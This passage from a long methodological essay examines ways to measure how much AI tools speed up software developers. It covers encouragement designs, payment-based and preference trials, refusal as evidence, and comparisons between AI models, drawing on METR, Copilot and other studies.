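Recording how long the withheld tasks take with AI would help further. Suppose developers withhold a fifth of their tasks, forecast that each would take 20 hours by hand, and complete each in two hours with AI. If the average forecast is within a factor of two of the truth, the real T0 is between 10 and 40 hours, and the uplift on these tasks is between 5 and 20. Combined with 1.06 on the submitted tasks, the overall uplift is between 1.45 and 1.91. That range depends on the factor of two, which the researcher has chosen. The researcher could test it by comparing forecasts with actual times for no-AI tasks in the trial, though developers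 may forecast less accurately for the tasks they avoid.

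## Can random encouragement replace a ban on AI?

Researchers can use an encouragement design, in which they randomly encourage people to use AI or to work without it but leave the choice to them, instead of banning AI for some tasks. Encouragement to use AI could be a free license, a training course or a reminder, and encouragement to work without it could be a request to try the next task by hand. A developer who would refuse a ban has little reason to refuse this, and she can enter her 20-hour tasks without fearing that she will be forced to do them without AI. Researchers then estimate uplift by dividing the effect of the encouragement on completion time by its effect on AI use.

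### How the ratio works

Suppose researchers send a random half of a company's developers a reminder to use AI, and the developers are of three types:

| | Share of developers | Use AI with the reminder | Use AI without it | Uplift from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-users | 60% | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Compliers | 20% | Yes | No | 1.25 |
| Never-users | 20% | No | No | None, since they don't use it |

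Only the compliers change what they do, so any difference between the two halves comes from them. The reminder raises AI use from 60% to 80% and lowers the average log time by 0.2 × log 1.25, or 0.0446, which is a time saving of about 4%. Dividing 0.0446 by the 0.20 rise in use gives 0.223, the logarithm of 1.25. In general,

log uplift for compliers = (average log time without the push − average log time with it) / (share using AI with the push − share using AI without it).

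*Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* (Imbens and Angrist, 1994) proved that, under certain conditions, a ratio of this kind gives the average effect for compliers. Economists call this effect a local average treatment effect.

Researchers can work out what share of people are compliers, even though they can't identify them individually. Anyone who uses AI without encouragement must be an always-user, and anyone who doesn't use it despite encouragement must be a never-user. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* gives an example in which 10% of people are always-users, 10% are never-users, and the other 80% are compliers. If the encouraged and unencouraged groups differ by 40 on average, the average effect on compliers is 40/0.8, or 50.

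The table's estimate of 1.25 is correct for a fifth of the developers. The average uplift across all developers is 2.02, because most of the benefit goes to always-users. If the always-users' uplift were 30 instead of 3, the estimate would still be 1.25.

This is the design's main weakness for the problem METR faced. Developers who turn down a study because they won't work without AI are mostly always-users, at least when the encouragement is mild. The estimate therefore excludes them, even though an encouragement design brings them into the study.

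### What the push must not do

The ratio is right only if researchers assign the encouragement at random, the encouragement affects completion times only by changing whether people use AI, and it doesn't lead anyone to do the opposite of what it encourages. Random assignment is easy to arrange, but Imbens and Angrist pointed out that it doesn't rule out a direct effect of the encouragement on completion times.

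Training is a risky form of encouragement because it can also change how well always-users work with AI. In the example, if a course raises their uplift from 3 to 3.3, the estimate for compliers rises from 1.25 to 1.66. Encouragement can also make people use AI badly. In METR's first trial, several developers told Becker and colleagues that taking part had sometimes led them to overuse AI. Those who said they had been experimenting with AI or using it as much as possible were slowed more than those who used it as usual.

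Statisticians call people "defiers" if encouragement leads them to do the opposite. For example, a course that covers AI's weaknesses may persuade some developers to use it less. Suppose 10% of developers are compliers with an uplift of 1.5 and 5% are defiers with an uplift of 3. The ratio then gives an uplift of 0.75, an apparent slowdown, even though AI speeds up both groups.

Imbens and Angrist illustrate the problem with two officials who screen applicants for a social program. One official may admit more people overall but still reject some whom the other would have accepted. Angrist, Imbens and Rubin discuss such conditions at greater length in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (1993, published in a journal in 1996).

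### When nearly everyone already uses AI

If a reminder raises AI use only from 90% to 95%, researchers have to divide by 0.05, which multiplies any chance difference between the groups by 20. Chance differences shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the study needs 20², or 400, times as many people as a trial that everyone obeyed. The variance formula in Imbens and Angrist gives the same rule, if the groups are of equal size and the unexplained variation stays the same:

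sample needed, relative to a fully obeyed trial = 1 / (change in the share using AI)².

| AI use without the push | AI use with the push | Sample needed, relative to a fully obeyed trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 |
| 20% | 90% | 2 |
| 50% | 70% | 25 |
| 85% | 95% | 100 |
| 90% | 95% | 400 |

METR's second trial had about 800 tasks. If its participants fully obeyed their assignments, a trial using the reminder in the last row would need at least 320,000 tasks to be as precise. With only as many tasks as METR's newly recruited developers contributed, the reminder trial's 95% confidence interval would run from about a twelfth of the estimated uplift to 12 times the estimate.

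A larger sample doesn't help if the encouragement directly affects how fast people work. Suppose the reminder makes everyone who gets it work 1% faster, whether or not they use AI. Dividing by 0.05 turns that 1% into an error of about 22% in the estimated uplift.

### Copilot at three companies

Encouragement was more practical when fewer developers used AI. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyzed three experiments that companies ran in 2022 and 2023 with GitHub Copilot, which then mainly suggested code as a developer typed. The companies randomly chose who got access and when, and nobody had to use it. The outcome was the number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) a developer completed each week.

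| | Microsoft | Accenture | Unnamed electronics manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2022 to April 2023 | July to December 2023 | September to October 2023 |
| Developers | 1,746 | 320 | 3,054 |
| Push toward Copilot | Access and emails | Access, emails, training and encouragement from managers | Access, with invitation dates in random order |
| Increase in pull requests from using Copilot | 27% (2% to 53%) | 18% (−19% to 55%) | 54% (−30% to 138%) |

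The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors. Pooling the three experiments gives a 26% increase, with an interval from 6% to 46%. If developers worked the same hours and their pull requests stayed the same size, the uplift is 1.26.

These intervals are wide for a study of almost 5,000 developers, partly because the number of pull requests varies so much and partly because take-up was low. In the first two weeks at Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot signed up. Two reminders in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%. About 0.5% of the control group also had access because they worked on related products. The gap in use between the two groups therefore grew from 8 percentage points to 42, which cut the required sample from about 156 times that of a trial with full compliance to less than six times.

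The larger gap in use didn't last long. Microsoft ended the experiment early, in April, because developers in the control group had heard about AI coding tools and wanted access. At Accenture, take-up leveled off at just over 60%. The third company invited everyone within about six weeks, which left little time to compare developers with and without access. Cui and colleagues gave more weight to periods when the gap was larger.

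They also described a fourth experiment, which Accenture abandoned after a layoff affected 42% of the participants. Its estimate was a 39% decrease in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 points. Including this experiment lowers the pooled increase from 26% to 21%.

Even the direction in which compliers differed from other developers is uncertain. Cui and colleagues suggested that compliers might be junior developers who still read every email and have a lot to gain from Copilot, or developers who write little code and gain less. A non-randomized comparison of adopters with non-adopters gave results in opposite directions at Microsoft and Accenture.

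These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Their compliers were people who tried a code-completion tool because their employer offered it, whereas the developers in METR's second trial already used agents and were avoiding work without them.

### Optional AI at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ratio outside programming. It analyzes a four-week experiment that Alibaba ran in early 2024 with 5,940 recently hired customer-service workers. About half got an AI assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. They could send a suggestion as written, edit it or ignore it, and 17.9% of the workers with the assistant never used a suggestion.

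Access to the assistant reduced the time needed to identify a customer's problem by 7.9% and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%. Using it in every chat, compared with none, would reduce them by an estimated 27.6% and 4.1%. Neither access nor use had a measurable effect on how often customers came back with the same problem.

Ni and colleagues checked for a direct effect of access in workers who had the assistant but never used it. These workers' results didn't change significantly. This suggests that having the suggestions on screen made little difference to people who ignored them, but it doesn't show whether reading a suggestion helped someone who then typed their own reply. Such a chat is recorded as unassisted. If the suggestion helped, the ratio divides its benefit among too few chats and exaggerates the effect of using the assistant.

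The compliers were also unrepresentative. Workers with lower customer ratings before the experiment used the assistant more, and their ratings improved more, while ratings fell among the top fifth of workers. The effect on people who chose to use AI is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if Alibaba made everyone use it.

### When people ignore a ban

If some people ignore a ban on AI, the ban works as strong encouragement not to use it, and researchers can use the same ratio. In METR's first trial, AI use differed between the two conditions by about 78 percentage points (84% against 6%). Dividing the log of 1.19 by 0.78 converts the 19% slowdown from permitting AI into a 25% slowdown from using it.

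This correction depends on what counts as using AI. The 84% includes only tasks on which developers prompted a model, but Becker and colleagues report that developers used AI autocomplete on the vast majority of AI-allowed tasks. If autocomplete counts, the gap could be as large as 94 points, and the slowdown from using AI would be only 20%.

The ban was less effective in the business-problem experiment by Cruces and colleagues, which ran online in Argentina between September and November 2025. The researchers told participants not to consult outside sources, and their software recorded when someone left the page and saved a copy of each answer every minute. In the no-AI group, 31% left the page during the task. Some of their answers contained direct signs of AI use, such as pieces of a chatbot conversation. Other answers suddenly grew longer, by about as much as the answers of people using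 the assistant.

Cruces and colleagues concluded that 13% of the no-AI group had probably used AI, 6% based on direct signs and another 7% based on sudden growth. In the AI group, 84% used the assistant. The gap in use was 70 percentage points among less-educated participants and 71 among the others.

The reported effect of being given access was 1.24 standard deviations for less-educated participants and 0.83 for the others. Dividing by the gaps in AI use gives about 1.77 and 1.17 for compliers. The correction doesn't change the conclusion that AI helped less-educated participants more.

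The corrected figures depend on how accurately AI use was detected. Detection could have missed a participant who asked a chatbot on a phone and typed out the answer without leaving the page. Cruces and colleagues detected AI use by 11% of the less-educated no-AI group. If the true share was 22%, the gap falls to 59 points and the effect for compliers rises to 2.1 standard deviations. Detection could also have wrongly counted someone who wrote an answer in a word processor and pasted it in.

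Participants could earn up to about $18 for a good answer, which gave the no-AI group a reason to cheat. Experts interviewed for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) suggested remedies such as blocking AI websites, lending participants restricted laptops and rewarding people for following the rules. They also suggested an amnesty after the study, so that people could admit to using AI without a penalty and researchers could exclude their data. It would be better to keep the data and use the confessions to measure AI use, because excluding these people would undo the random assignment.

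Some researchers enforce the ban in person. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study a topic and write an essay in a supervised room, with or without AI. Supervision works for a timed essay but would be hard to maintain over weeks of a developer's ordinary work. It also wouldn't help with people who refuse to join the study, and a stricter ban might drive more people away.

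### Asking people to skip AI

When 90% of people already use AI, encouraging its use can change the behavior of at most 10%, while discouraging it could affect far more. Researchers could randomly select tasks and ask developers to do them without AI, but let them decline. METR didn't list this design among its alternatives in February 2026, and no one appears to have published such a trial with experienced developers by early December.

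The developer in the earlier example has ten tasks, eight with an uplift of 1.06 and two long ones with an uplift of 10. If she would normally use AI on all ten, but would agree to skip it on only four of the short tasks when asked, those four are the compliers and the estimated uplift is 1.06. The trial gave the same estimate when she withheld the long tasks, and it is well below her true average of 1.67.

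But researchers now know more about what the estimate leaves out. The requests reduce her AI use by 40 percentage points, so the 1.06 applies to about 40% of her tasks. Researchers also have her forecasts and her times with AI for the long tasks, which she would have kept out of a trial that banned AI.

Researchers could learn more by making stronger requests. Imbens and Angrist also covered encouragement of several strengths, for which researchers can calculate a separate ratio between any two levels. Suppose developers use AI on 95% of tasks when nobody asks them to skip it, 85% after a mild request and 60% after a stronger one. If the uplift is 1.1 on the tasks that the mild request changes and 1.4 on the additional tasks that the stronger one changes, it is probably higher still on the remaining 60%, but the data don't show by how much. Researchers can make a request stronger by offering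 money, and the amount people ask for is also informative.

Asking people to skip AI can also directly affect the productivity of those who keep using it. A developer who doesn't want to give it up may compromise by using one agent instead of three. She counts as an AI user whether or not she gets the request, but the request makes her slower. The ratio then includes her lost time as if it came from compliers working without AI, so it overstates their uplift. To detect this, researchers need to record how much AI people use, as well as whether they use it.

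### Offering a stronger tool

Researchers can also find compliers among people who would never give up AI, by randomly offering some of them a better model or a larger usage allowance. Someone who always uses AI may switch to a better version only if she gets the offer, and she gives up nothing by accepting it.

Companies could run such trials cheaply, because they often introduce new tools in stages. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this an underused research opportunity. If a company chooses the order at random, the people still waiting serve as a control group, and nobody has to agree to work without AI. The comparison ends when everyone has the new tool.

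However, the result is the uplift from the upgrade, not from AI as a whole. If a developer's uplift is 3 with her old tool and 3.3 with the new one, the trial will find an uplift of 1.1. It would find the same if the two figures were 30 and 33.

Researchers must also divide by the share of people who switch to the stronger tool, rather than by the change in the share using any AI. Suppose the offer shortens everyone's tasks by 10% and raises the share using any AI from 95% to 96%. Dividing by that one-point change would give an uplift of about 38,000. The calculation fails because the better tool speeds up people who were already using AI, and the ratio is valid only if the offer has no such direct effect.

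With a larger allowance, researchers can divide the effect on productivity by the increase in AI use to estimate the value of a little more use. That can't easily be turned into the value of all AI use. Developers presumably spend a limited allowance on the tasks where AI helps most, so an extra hour of agent time is probably worth less than the hours they already had. Multiplying the value of an extra hour by the total number of hours would then understate how much they would lose without AI.

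## Can people be paid to work without AI, and what does their price reveal?

A developer who turns down a request to work without AI may agree for enough money. In February 2026, METR listed shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, as a way to get more developers to work as assigned. The smallest payment a person would take, which economists call their willingness to accept, is also useful because researchers can record it even for people who end up keeping AI.

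### What the payment has to cover

A fixed payment for doing one task without AI must cover the extra hours and any dislike of working by hand:

price = value of an hour × (T0 − T1) + dislike.

The developer in the ten-task example loses about seven minutes by doing a short task without AI and 18 hours by doing a long one. If she values an hour at $100 and doesn't mind working by hand, her price is $12 for a short task and $1,800 for a long one. A researcher who offers a flat amount would have to pay $1,800 per no-AI task to get all ten into the trial, which comes to $9,000 if the coin flip assigns five of them to be done without AI. Paying her price for each no-AI task would cost about $1,850 on average. But if she knows the researcher will pay whatever she asks, she will ask for more.

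Lump sums also make cheating tempting. A participant who accepts $1,800 to do the long task without AI could secretly hand it to an agent and finish in two hours. Hourly pay removes that temptation but gives her no reason to work quickly.

The price a participant asks to work without AI doesn't measure uplift, even if she reports it truthfully. Suppose she values her time at $100 an hour. She would ask $200 to give up AI on a four-hour task that it cuts to two hours (an uplift of 2), and the same $200 on a 22-hour task that it cuts to 20 (an uplift of 1.1), because AI saves two hours on each. If she hated doing a task by hand, she might ask $200 even though AI didn't speed it up at all. Researchers still need to observe how long the work takes without AI.

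### Getting an honest price

In 1964, Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak described a procedure that removes the reason to exaggerate. In an AI trial it would work like this:

1. The developer describes a task and forecasts how long it will take with and without AI.
2. She names the smallest payment for which she would do it without AI, say $300.
3. The researcher draws an offer at random, with every amount from $0 to $1,000 equally likely.
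4. If the offer is at least $300, she does the task without AI and receives the whole offer, even if it is $800. If the offer is lower, she may use AI and receives nothing extra.

Her answer affects whether she works without AI, but not how much she is paid if she does. If her true price is $300 but she says $500, she misses out on a $400 offer she would have wanted. If she says $100, an offer of $200 commits her to working without AI for $100 less than her true price.

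Small errors cost her very little, though. If the offers run from zero to R,

expected loss = (stated price − true price)² / (2 × R).

Saying $500 instead of $300 costs her $20 on average, and being wrong by $50 costs $1.25, so she has a reason to be honest but little reason to think hard about the exact amount.

Participants also have to understand the rules. *PRISM-X* (2026), which used a version of the procedure to price subscriptions to AI assistants, told people that their bids would not affect the price and tested their understanding with the bids of two invented customers. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people bid for the chance to do a task with an AI tool and earn $0.50 if they succeeded, so their bids depended partly on how likely they thought they were to succeed. Both experiments asked what people would pay to get AI. Developers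 who already have it would be giving it up, and people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

### Selective trials

*Selective Trials* (Chassang, Padro I Miquel and Snowberg, 2012) proposes a family of experiments in which participants influence their own chance of treatment, for instance by how much they would pay for it. The experiments are meant for cases where researchers can't observe participants' effort. If AI doesn't speed up a group of developers, the tool may be poor, or the developers may have doubted it and barely tried. Selective trials help separate these explanations because researchers can compare eager participants with reluctant ones.

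The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure is a selective trial. A developer who states a price of $300 has a 70% chance of having to work without AI, because 70% of the offers are at least that high, while a developer who states $900 has a 10% chance. Among tasks with the same stated price, only the random offer determines which ones developers do without AI, so comparing times with and without AI is fair. This holds even if developers misstate their prices, because the offer doesn't depend on the price they state.

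Suppose developers submit 300 tasks that each take two hours with AI. They value their time at $100 an hour and want an extra $100 for each task they do without AI, because they find it unpleasant.

| Price | Tasks | Done without AI | Hours without AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | 100 | 88 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| $300 | 100 | 70 | 4 | 2 |
| $900 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The average uplift, calculated in logs, is 2.22. Comparing all the no-AI tasks with all the others gives 1.54, because developers were happy to do most of the no-AI tasks by hand. Researchers can correct this by calculating the uplift separately at each price and then averaging. This counts the ten expensive no-AI tasks as if there were 100, but ten tasks are too few for a reliable average.

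The procedure is also expensive because it pays developers the offer rather than their own price. These 168 no-AI tasks would cost about $104,000, and nearly half of that would go to tasks that developers would have done without AI for $120 each. Making low offers more common would save money, but developers would then do even fewer of the $900 tasks without AI.

### From prices to a curve

The uplifts in the table are points on a curve of marginal treatment effects. The marginal treatment effect at a price is the average effect for people who would only just accept that price. In logs,

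marginal effect at price w = average log T0 at price w − average log T1 at price w.

Averaging the curve over everyone, with more weight on common prices, gives the average log uplift, and averaging over part of it gives the effect for compliers. If researchers instead offered $200 for some tasks and $400 for others, at random, the difference between the two groups would come from the tasks priced between those amounts. In the example these are the $300 tasks, so the ratio from the previous section would give an uplift of 2. Fixed offers are easier to explain, but each pair covers only one stretch of the curve.

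### Pricing water filters in Ghana

Berry, Fischer and Guiteras (2020), in *Eliciting and utilizing willingness-to-pay*, used the procedure to sell household water filters in northern Ghana. They made offers to 1,265 women in 15 villages. Most were mothers, and only 9% had ever attended school. About half named a bid, and the others got an offer at a fixed price, chosen at random from three.

The women practiced by bidding for a bar of soap. After each bid, the surveyor asked whether the woman would still want the item at a slightly higher price, and let her raise the bid until she was satisfied. The woman then drew a wooden bead with a price on it from a cup. Of the 272 women who drew a price no higher than their bid for the filter, 269 paid. The median bid was 2.5 cedis, about 10 to 15% of what it cost to make and deliver a filter.

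After a month, the filters had reduced the share of young children with recent diarrhea by about 7 percentage points, from 21%, and the benefit barely varied with the mother's bid. After a year, however, among households that had bid less than the median, children with a filter had more diarrhea than children without one. The estimated benefit became positive at bids of about 3 cedis and peaked at about 4.5. Differences in filter use may explain some of this. Among buyers who had bid 2 cedis, 35% had filtered water ready to drink, compared with 59% of those who had bid 4.

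The bids were the same in both follow-ups but predicted benefit in only one. Researchers therefore can't assume that developers who ask for more money to work without AI have higher uplift, and a relationship found with one generation of AI tools may not hold for the next. The dollar amounts also need cautious interpretation, because more women accepted the fixed offers than the bids implied. Berry and colleagues attributed much of that gap to risk aversion.

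An AI trial would be harder to run in one respect, because a developer who accepts payment to give up AI must then avoid using it for the whole task, whereas the women in Ghana only had to pay.

### People whom no offer would move

A developer who would never give up AI can still join this kind of trial by naming a price above the highest offer. Researchers would then have her forecasts and her task times with AI, and they could count how many developers name such a price. METR had none of this information for the developers who refused to join its second trial. But the trial can't measure uplift for developers who price themselves above the highest offer, because they never work without AI.

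Extending the curve to them is extrapolation. Suppose some developers have a price of $3,000. In the table, uplift rises from 2 at $300 to 5 at $900. If uplift then levels off, theirs is 5. If log uplift keeps rising linearly with the logarithm of the price, their uplift is 14. If log uplift rises linearly with the price itself, their uplift is more than 120. Nothing in the data favors one of these assumptions over the others.

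A researcher could assume only that uplift never falls as the price rises, which makes 5 the minimum for this group. Even that assumption may be wrong, because in Ghana the estimated benefit declined again at the highest bids, though the estimates there were imprecise.

This group can be large enough to change the average price substantially. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) asked roughly 1,900 American AI users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a random amount between $1 and $500. The choice was hypothetical, and each person saw only one amount. The median price was about $11 and the average was $124.50. But 12% of people refused even $500, and the average counts their price as $500. If their price were $3,000, the average would be about $425.

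### Letting some people choose

Medical researchers have a similar problem. *A novel preference-informed complementary trial (PICT) design for clinical trial research* explains that patients with strong preferences may refuse random assignment, or drop out or switch if they get the treatment they didn't want. In 1989, Gerta Rücker proposed a two-stage trial. Researchers first randomly divide patients into a group that may choose its treatment and a group that may not, then randomly assign treatments within the second group.

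Whether participants get to choose their condition must itself be randomized. *A scoping review on two-stage randomized preference trial* (Chen and Wang, 2023) points out that asking patients for their preference first, and randomizing only those who have none or who agree to be randomized, produces an observational study in which preference is confounded with treatment.

With AI there would be three groups, one that must work without AI, one that must use it and one that may choose. Suppose 80% of the third group choose AI and take two hours per task, and the other 20% work without it and also take two hours. The group that must work without AI averages 3.48 hours. Because assignment was random, about 80% of that group would also have chosen AI. Walter, Turner and colleagues (2017), in *Estimation of treatment preference effects in clinical trials*, use this fact to recover the average that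 nobody observed:

log T0 of choosers = (average log T0 of everyone − 0.2 × log T0 of non-choosers) / 0.8.

The answer is four hours, so the uplift for people who choose AI is 2. If the group that must use AI averages 2.09 hours, the same steps give 2.5 hours for people who would rather not use it. Their uplift is 0.8, so AI slows them down. The average uplift for everyone is 1.67. *What Can We Learn From A Doubly Randomized Preference Trial?* (2017) shows that the design can identify each of the three averages.

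METR's trials already contain two of the three groups, one where AI is banned and one where developers can choose whether to use it. Adding a group that must use AI would show how much it helps on tasks where developers normally skip it, but those are not the tasks missing from METR's data. People who refuse to risk working without AI would still have a reason to stay away, although the risk would be smaller if only a quarter of the tasks went to the no-AI group.

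Giving people a choice seems to keep them in a trial. Across the six mental health trials that Chen and Wang reviewed, 18.3% of patients dropped out when they could choose, against 28.7% when they couldn't. In Women Take Pride, a preference trial of programs for women with heart disease, women were also more likely to comply if they had been given the program they wanted. Preference can affect outcomes too. In one of the six reviewed trials, which compared cognitive behavioral therapy with yoga for anxious older adults, the effect of getting the preferred treatment was 1.54 points on a worry scale, almost as large as the 1.60-point difference between the treatments. Such effects are hard to interpret because patients may choose what suits them, or they may do worse because they are disappointed. An AI trial would have the same difficulty with developers who slow down when they lose AI.

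Researchers can also ask people which condition they prefer and then randomize them regardless of the answer. *Incorporating Preferences Into Treatment Assignment Problems* (2023) points out that people have no particular reason to tell the truth when their answer changes nothing. Dean Knox and co-authors (2019) addressed this by asking everyone's preference and then letting a random subset choose their condition. They used both the stated preferences and the actual choices to calculate bounds on the effect among people who would choose each option.

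*A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs* (2026) allows for people who refuse their assignment. If everyone who refuses goes to their stated favorite instead, researchers can estimate the effect for people who prefer AI but would accept working without it. This estimate again excludes developers who would never accept working without AI.

### METR's question about salaries

In METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for one month. For someone who earns $10,000 a month, that is $2,900.

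If people earned exactly what their output was worth, we could use this answer to calculate how much AI raises the value of their output. Someone whose output is worth V times as much with AI would lose 1 − 1/V of their income without it. Setting this to 29% gives V = 1/0.71, or about 1.41. METR thought the result was broadly consistent with what respondents said about the value of AI to their work, but considered it weak evidence.

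One reason is the quality of the data. The question was hypothetical, and METR had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate each person's salary from their employer and location. Answers varied enormously, and going by their answers, some people would have paid more than their entire estimated wage.

METR's main objection was that employees don't receive most of the value they create. If AI raises a developer's output by $5,000 a month and her salary is fixed, her employer gains the $5,000. Her price for working without AI then reflects convenience, enjoyment and perhaps fear of falling behind her colleagues. It could be far below the value of the extra output, or above it if AI makes her work pleasant without making it more productive.

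METR proposed taking away respondents' AI for a month with some probability, to give them a reason to answer carefully. Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018) similarly offered people money to give up Facebook for a month, when they might really have to, in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*. If METR also recorded what people produced during that month, it could compare those who lost AI with those who accepted the same payment but kept AI. The comparison would cover everything they did at work, including changes in which tasks they took on.

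METR also suggested asking employers for their price, since employers receive the gains, and asking workers about other tools. If workers would give up a similar share of their salary to keep their calendar software, the 29% would be weak evidence about AI in particular. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* describes a July 2026 survey that already asks the public about everyday products alongside AI.

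### Is refusal evidence of high uplift?

Economists often infer what people value from what they do, an approach called revealed preference. A developer who turns down paid work because of the ban on AI gives up money, so her refusal is more informative than a survey answer.

Suppose a task takes her one hour with AI and U hours without it, so U is the uplift. She would do the task anyway, and a trial offers her w dollars an hour to let a coin flip decide whether she may use AI. On average she would earn w × (U + 1)/2 and lose (U − 1)/2 hours. If she values an hour at v dollars and cares only about time and money, she refuses when

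U > (v + w) / (v − w),

provided that v is greater than w. If it isn't, she never refuses. The table applies this to METR's two rates of pay.

| Value of an hour to her | Refuses $50 an hour if she expects an uplift above | Refuses $150 an hour if she expects an uplift above |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | Never refuses | Never refuses |
| $75 | 5 | Never refuses |
| $100 | 3 | Never refuses |
| $200 | 1.67 | 7 |
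| $300 | 1.4 | 3 |

If she values her time at $100 an hour, her refusal of METR's later rate suggests that she expects AI to make her more than three times as fast. But she would have accepted the earlier rate whatever uplift she expected. The pay cut could therefore have caused refusals even if nobody's opinion of AI had changed.

The calculation also ignores how the work feels. METR quoted some developers who said they enjoyed using AI or found manual work unbearable. If the developer in the table's third row would pay $40 to avoid the unpleasantness of each hour without AI, she refuses $50 an hour when she expects an uplift above 1.67, rather than above 3.

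Her refusal is based on the uplift she expects, and she may be wrong about it. Developers in METR's first trial forecast an uplift about 1.57 times the measured one. If she makes the same error, her true uplift is about 1.9 when she expects 3. If she also dislikes manual work as much as in the last paragraph, she could refuse even if her true uplift were only 1.06. Developers may have become better judges of their uplift since early 2025.

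Losing practice can also raise a developer's uplift from AI. Suppose a task took her three hours before she ever used AI and takes two with AI now. If she has become rusty and would now need four hours by hand, her current uplift is 2, but AI has made her only 1.5 times as fast as she used to be. Her refusal to work without AI reflects the uplift of 2. In customer service, by contrast, workers seem to have learned from AI. *The Economics of Generative AI*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that when an AI system that suggested replies went down, workers who had been using it still outperformed those who never had. Developers may learn less from an agent that writes the code for them, and *(Im)Paired Programming* found that coding agents harm understanding.

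The employer's share of the gains mainly affects what we can infer from people who agree to work without AI. An employee on a fixed salary may accept a small payment to give up AI even if it doubles her output, so her willingness to join a trial is poor evidence that her uplift is low. Open-source developers working in their own time keep the hours they save, so their refusals tell us more about uplift than employees' refusals do.

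Researchers could test the link between refusal and uplift by randomizing the pay in their invitations. Suppose 40% of developers join when offered $50 an hour and 70% when offered $150, and the measured uplift is 1.1 in the first group and 1.3 in the second. If everyone who accepts $50 would also accept $150, the second group consists of 40 developers like those in the first and 30 who needed the higher rate. The average log uplift of those 30 is

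(0.7 × log 1.3 − 0.4 × log 1.1) / 0.3,

which is an uplift of 1.62. Refusing $50 would then be a sign of higher uplift. If both groups had an uplift of 1.1, the extra developers would have the same uplift as the others, and their refusals would be about something else.

To keep the pay itself from affecting how people work, researchers could raise everyone's pay to $150 after they join. This works only if participants don't expect the raise, as Berry and colleagues note about surprise discounts. The trial would also need far more than METR's 57 developers, because the calculation divides by 0.3, and researchers would still learn nothing about the 30% who turn down $150.

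## Can uplift be measured without a no-AI group?

Developers who refuse to work without AI can still take part in studies that let them keep it. Researchers then need another comparison, such as work done with an older AI model, work done during a sudden ban on AI, firms that adopted AI later, or someone's guess about how long the work would have taken without AI. Each of these avoids some of the selection bias that made METR's second trial unreliable, but introduces some of its own.

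### Comparing two models

In its November 2026 pilot, METR randomly assigned participants to work with one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 from February or Fable 5 from June. Everyone had eight hours of active working time for the same research task, which was to make a fine-tuning script (a program that further trains an existing AI model) run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8.

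Nobody had to give up AI, so enthusiasts had much less reason to refuse to take part. Participants also couldn't withhold the tasks they most wanted to use AI for, because METR chose the task. The pilot measured how far people got in a fixed time, so everyone who stayed for the eight hours had a result, even if they could have improved the script further. Counting only active time avoids much of the confusion over what to record while an agent works alone.

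However, the result depends heavily on METR's choice of task. Shortening a script's running time suits an AI agent because it can repeatedly change the script and time it, without asking anyone whether the result is better. Much research lacks such a clear score, and a stronger model may help more or less with that research than with this task.

The ratio also depends on which result is chosen as the target. Suppose the script takes an hour to run at first. The Opus 4.6 group gets it down to 30 minutes after four hours of work and 25 minutes after eight, while the Fable 5 group reaches 30 minutes after 3.2 hours and 25 minutes after 4.4. The speedup is 1.25 for the 30-minute target and 1.8 for the 25-minute target. If only the Fable 5 group ever reaches 20 minutes, the ratio is undefined for that target.

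Differences between participants also affect the estimate, because each person uses only one model. If their completion times had a standard deviation of 0.5 in logs, a typical participant would be faster or slower than average by a factor of about 1.6. With ten people per model, a measured speedup of 1.8 would then have a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 to 2.8. With 100 people per model, the interval would be about 1.6 to 2.1. METR published the pilot as a research note, a format it describes as unpolished and less thoroughly reviewed than its full research posts. The 1.8 figure is therefore a first estimate for one task and a poor basis for a general claim about Fable 5.

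### Chaining the ratios

A comparison of two models gives the uplift from an upgrade. To get the uplift over working without AI, researchers would have to multiply it by an earlier result:

T0 / Tnew = (T0 / Told) × (Told / Tnew),

where Told and Tnew are the times with the older and newer models. On a log scale the links add up. The calculation is exact if Told is the same quantity in both links, meaning the same people doing the same tasks in the same way.

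METR's returning developers had an uplift of 1.22 in the trial that began in August 2025. Multiplying by 1.8 gives 2.2, but that number has little meaning because it leaves out any change in uplift between the AI tools of late 2025 and Opus 4.6, which did not exist when the trial began. The 1.22 estimate is also uncertain, and its confidence interval alone would put the product anywhere from 1.7 to 2.9.

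Mixing different kinds of task can do more damage. The next table is invented, but the 1.8 in it is the pilot's.

| | Older model against no AI | Newer model against older | Newer model against no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine fixes | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Speeding up scripts | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.98 |

If a developer does equal numbers of routine fixes and scripts, her geometric mean uplift with the newer model is 2.8. A researcher who takes the first link from a trial of routine fixes and the second from a trial of scripts will get 4 × 1.8, or 7.2. Taking the first link from the scripts trial and the second from the routine fixes trial gives 1.1.

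Some evidence suggests that upgrades differ this much between tasks. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, cites an experiment by Merali in which each year of model progress cut the time taken on assigned consulting, data-analysis and management tasks by about 8%, an uplift of 1.09. In METR's pilot, the uplift was 1.8 for two models released about four months apart.

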